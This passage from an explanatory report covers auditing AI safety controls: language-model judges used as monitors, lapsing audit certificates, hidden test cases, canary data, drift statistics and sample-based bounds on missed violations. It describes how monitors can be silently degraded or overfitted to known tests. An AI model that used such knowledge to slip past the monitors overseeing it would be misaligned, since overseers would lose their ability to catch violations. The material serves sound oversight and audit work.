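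Engineers most easily make policy by accident when they set thresholds. Suppose an engineer in the earlier example raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 because reviewers can't keep up. The check would then miss 30 more violations a day, and the procurement department might never find out. The software that stores the rules can prevent this by blocking a new threshold until the policy owner approves it.

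Auditors need some distance from the engineers. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who come from technical or safety teams may assess controls they recently helped design, and suggest cooling-off periods to prevent this. A small company may have to give one person two of the three jobs, but the person who builds a check should at least not be the one who certifies it.

### What continuous audit suits, and what it costs

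An internal audit department can't examine everything all the time. Gomez and colleagues divide its work at frontier AI developers into three layers, whose findings go out of date at different speeds.

| Layer | A typical question | How fast findings age | Suitable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do safeguards still withstand new attacks? | Fast | Every three to six months for the highest risks |
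| System | Do the logs and access controls work? | Moderately | Continuous where software can collect the evidence, otherwise yearly for stable controls |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release? | Slowly | Yearly |

Continuous audit suits the system layer best because much of the evidence is already digital. A program can confirm every hour that logging is switched on and that only authorised staff can reach an unreleased model. This also spares the safety team from repeatedly answering the same requests for logs and reports. But a program can't determine whether a board took a warning seriously, so auditors still have to interview people and read minutes.

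The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax shows why the system layer matters. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who looked only at governance documents could have missed the unpatched software. A daily check of installed software against a list of known vulnerabilities would have been much more likely to find it.

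Gomez and colleagues list the costs of continuous audit but give no figures. A company has to pay for monitoring infrastructure, engineers to maintain it, and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack. It also has to protect the large volume of sensitive data the system collects.

The audit software needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. Minkkinen and colleagues call this a potential "infinite regress". In practice, a company can end the regress by having people read a random sample of the original records.

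Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The arrangement can change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The paper bases its recommendations on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and doesn't measure how well any of the options works at an AI developer.

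### Certificates that lapse

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that outside auditors review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, including the system's configuration and its behaviour towards users.

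They also want certificates to lapse when the facts behind them change. Each certificate would list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also define which changes are material. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

Suppose an auditor certifies that a developer's monitor catches 90 percent of planted violations, and the developer then replaces the language model that acts as judge. An ordinary annual certificate would stay on the website for months, although nobody has tested the new judge. Under the proposal, replacing the judge would suspend the 90 percent claim.

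The hard part is defining a material change. If every edit to a model's instructions counts, a company that edits them weekly will hardly ever have a valid certificate, but if only new models count, an engineer could weaken a safeguard without affecting the certificate. Aviation and information security already issue certificates that stay valid only while certain conditions are met. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, however, that AI systems change more often and more subtly, and that experts haven't agreed on what should trigger a new review.

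The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The cost estimates are very rough, as Brundage and colleagues stress.

| Assurance level | Basis for the conclusions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company tells the auditors | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Mainly evidence the auditors gather themselves over several months | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Continuous access and specialised technical verification | Several million dollars a year |

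At level 2, auditors also verify that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can detect sloppy practices and cherry-picked test results, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 3 appears very difficult today, and level 4 appears infeasible. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

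### Access, cost and independence

Companies have good reason to limit auditors' access, since anyone who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could leak or steal the model. But Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors who see only policies and procedures can't confirm that anyone follows them. Without technical evidence such as logs and test results, auditors can say little about the model itself.

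There are compromises between giving outside auditors full access and giving them none. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had limited access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models for a fixed period. METR used written answers, interviews and a checklist to review a risk report by Anthropic, and rated the strength of the evidence. Researchers have also tried software that lets an auditor test a model while both sides keep their data secret, but so far only on small systems that aren't in production.

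Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which can easily afford a million dollars. Brundage and colleagues concede that a small startup might drop a product because it can't pay for even a basic audit. The shortage of auditors is a problem for everyone. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. If lawmakers demand audits faster than auditors can train, the audits will probably be shallow.

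Keeping auditors independent is the hardest of the three problems. Developers currently choose their evaluators and control access to future models, so an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Other professions limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may struggle to stay below that. Insurers or regulators could pay the auditors instead, or an industry levy could fund them. Brundage and colleagues consider these options promising but find little evidence on which works best. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

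They also consider internal audit too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders, although internal auditors usually see more.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its internal controls and its compliance with the law's provisions on safety frameworks. The law doesn't define "internal controls", but a system that monitors models against the developer's safety framework would plausibly count.

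The developer may black out parts of the report, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, before sending it to the state. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer only has to keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An official who suspects a company of hiding an embarrassing finding may therefore have trouble checking.

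California passed two auditing laws in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct the audits the laws cover. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The NIST participants described the same problem of differing rules, which now extends to auditors.

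### Keeping rules in step with the policy

An auditor who examines an order from March needs the rules that applied in March. The log records each rule's version number, but the company also has to keep every version of the rule, along with the policy text it came from.

When the policy changes, software can compare the old and new texts clause by clause. If each rule includes the ID of its source clause, as in Policy-to-Tests, the software can also list the rules that may need an update. Suppose the company changes "purchases above EUR 5,000" to "purchases above EUR 5,000, including delivery". The software flags the approval rule, and an engineer then adds delivery charges to the total that the program compares with the limit.

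Before the new rule takes effect, the company can run both versions on last month's orders and review every order where the results differ. An order of EUR 4,800 plus EUR 400 for delivery passed under the old rule but needs approval under the new one. If the procurement department sees that 300 orders would have needed approval instead of 40, it may want to reconsider the limit.

Comparing texts doesn't reveal every change in what a rule requires. For example, when OpenAI moved the Model Spec's duty on side effects to user level, the move affected any check on that duty, even where the duty's wording stayed the same. A requirement may also depend on another document. Comparing only the old and new versions of Article 72 of the AI Act would have missed the postponement of the requirements it relies on. A court ruling can also change what a law requires without changing its text. Each rule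 should therefore have a review date, much like the review intervals in Policy Cards, so that its owner looks at it even when the text hasn't changed.

### Retesting after a model change

A company that uses a language-model judge has to watch for changes in both the judge and the model behind the agent. It may rent both from a supplier. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, points out that suppliers update such models without changing the version name.

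*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible case. Researchers ran the same experiment on the same named version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect they were measuring appeared in all eight May runs and none of the eight June runs. They concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That is plausible, but a change in the software serving the model could have had the same result, and this is only one case.

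The evidence on announced updates is stronger. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of language models that graded essays. All five updates changed how severely the judge graded, and four also clearly changed its score on a standard measure of agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised that score by about 0.04, but updating from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by about 0.11, so a newer judge can be worse at a particular job. Grading essays isn't the same as applying a policy, but a company would be unwise to assume that its own judge is more stable.

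The usual remedy is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which software developers call a regression suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building it from the system's main tasks and past failures. The suite should run automatically whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change. It also makes sense to run a few of the cases every day, because suppliers may not announce changes. In the essay study, the researchers' fixed test items revealed within hours that a supplier had restricted access to one of the judges.

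*RADE* (2026) adds a second set of fresh cases, which can reveal problems with new kinds of input, and a simple statistic for comparing versions:

behavioural drift = cases with a different outcome / all cases tested

Suppose a regression suite contains 100 known violations, and both the old and the new judge flag 90 of them. Recall is unchanged, but the new judge catches eight violations the old one missed and misses eight the old one caught, so the drift is 16 percent. If all eight of the new misses are payments to new vendors, the company has a serious problem that can't be seen in the recall figure. Chishti likewise found that targeted tests of particular risks can reveal failures that don't show up in overall scores.

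Some drift is noise, because a judge can give different results on identical runs, as Weng and colleagues found. The company should therefore first run the old judge twice and compare the results. If those runs differ in six cases out of 100, a drift of 16 percent deserves attention and a drift of 7 percent probably doesn't. The statistic also misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as when a judge still denies an order but now gives the wrong reason.

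*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest response to a new version. When a supplier releases one, the company suspends the affected agent, discards the monitor's record of normal behaviour and builds a new record before the agent may resume work. That is reasonable for an agent that moves money but excessive for one that drafts meeting notes. Chishti's milder proposal blocks only the updates that fail the tests, but it works only if the company can keep using the old version in the meantime. After a silent update there may be no old version to return to, so the company needs a fallback, such as having people approve each payment until the tests pass.

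### Hidden test cases

Engineers can see the regression suite, and they fix every failure in it. After a while the check may pass all 200 cases without improving much on anything else, another example of Goodhart's law. Auditors therefore need test cases that the engineers have never seen.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors run such tests where the company can't observe them. The company should also promise not to keep the test cases or train on them. Auditors can add canary data, which is text that appears nowhere else. If a later model can reproduce that text, it was probably trained on the test.

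If a check catches 98 percent of the violations in the open suite and 75 percent of those in a hidden set of similar difficulty, the engineers have probably fitted it to the cases they knew. Without showing them the hidden cases, the auditor can tell them that the check misses approvals given by phone. But this feedback still reveals something about the hidden set, so the auditor has to keep writing new cases.

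Hidden cases don't cover violations that nobody thought of. To look for those, people have to read real actions that the check didn't flag.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an agent takes a million actions that the check doesn't flag. Auditors choose 3,000 of them at random, read them all and find no violations. If the true share of violations among the unflagged actions is p, the chance of such a clean sample is:

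chance of no violations = (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The auditors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that violations make up at most about 0.1 percent of the unflagged actions. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / number of actions read

A rate of 0.1 percent still allows 1,000 missed violations among the million actions. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't establish that.

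The result is even less informative about recall, because the clean sample is compatible with both high and low values. A check that flagged 90 real violations has a recall of 100 percent if it missed none, but about 8 percent if it missed 1,000.

Reading 3,000 actions at two minutes each takes 100 hours. Lowering the bound to 100 missed violations requires a clean sample of 30,000 actions, which takes 1,000 hours to read. The bound also assumes that the auditors recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 80 percent, the bound for 3,000 clean actions rises from 1,000 missed violations to about 1,250.

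Auditors can get more from the same hours by concentrating on the actions where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are payments to new vendors. If the auditors read 3,000 of those and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident that the check missed no more than about 20 violations in that group. They will have learned nothing about the other 980,000 actions, so they should spend some of their time sampling those too.

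Auditors can also spread the work over 30 days by reading 100 random actions a day. The daily samples add up to one sample of 3,000, provided the agent, the check and the policy stay the same throughout. If the supplier replaces the judge's model on day 20, the auditors have to restart the count for the new version.
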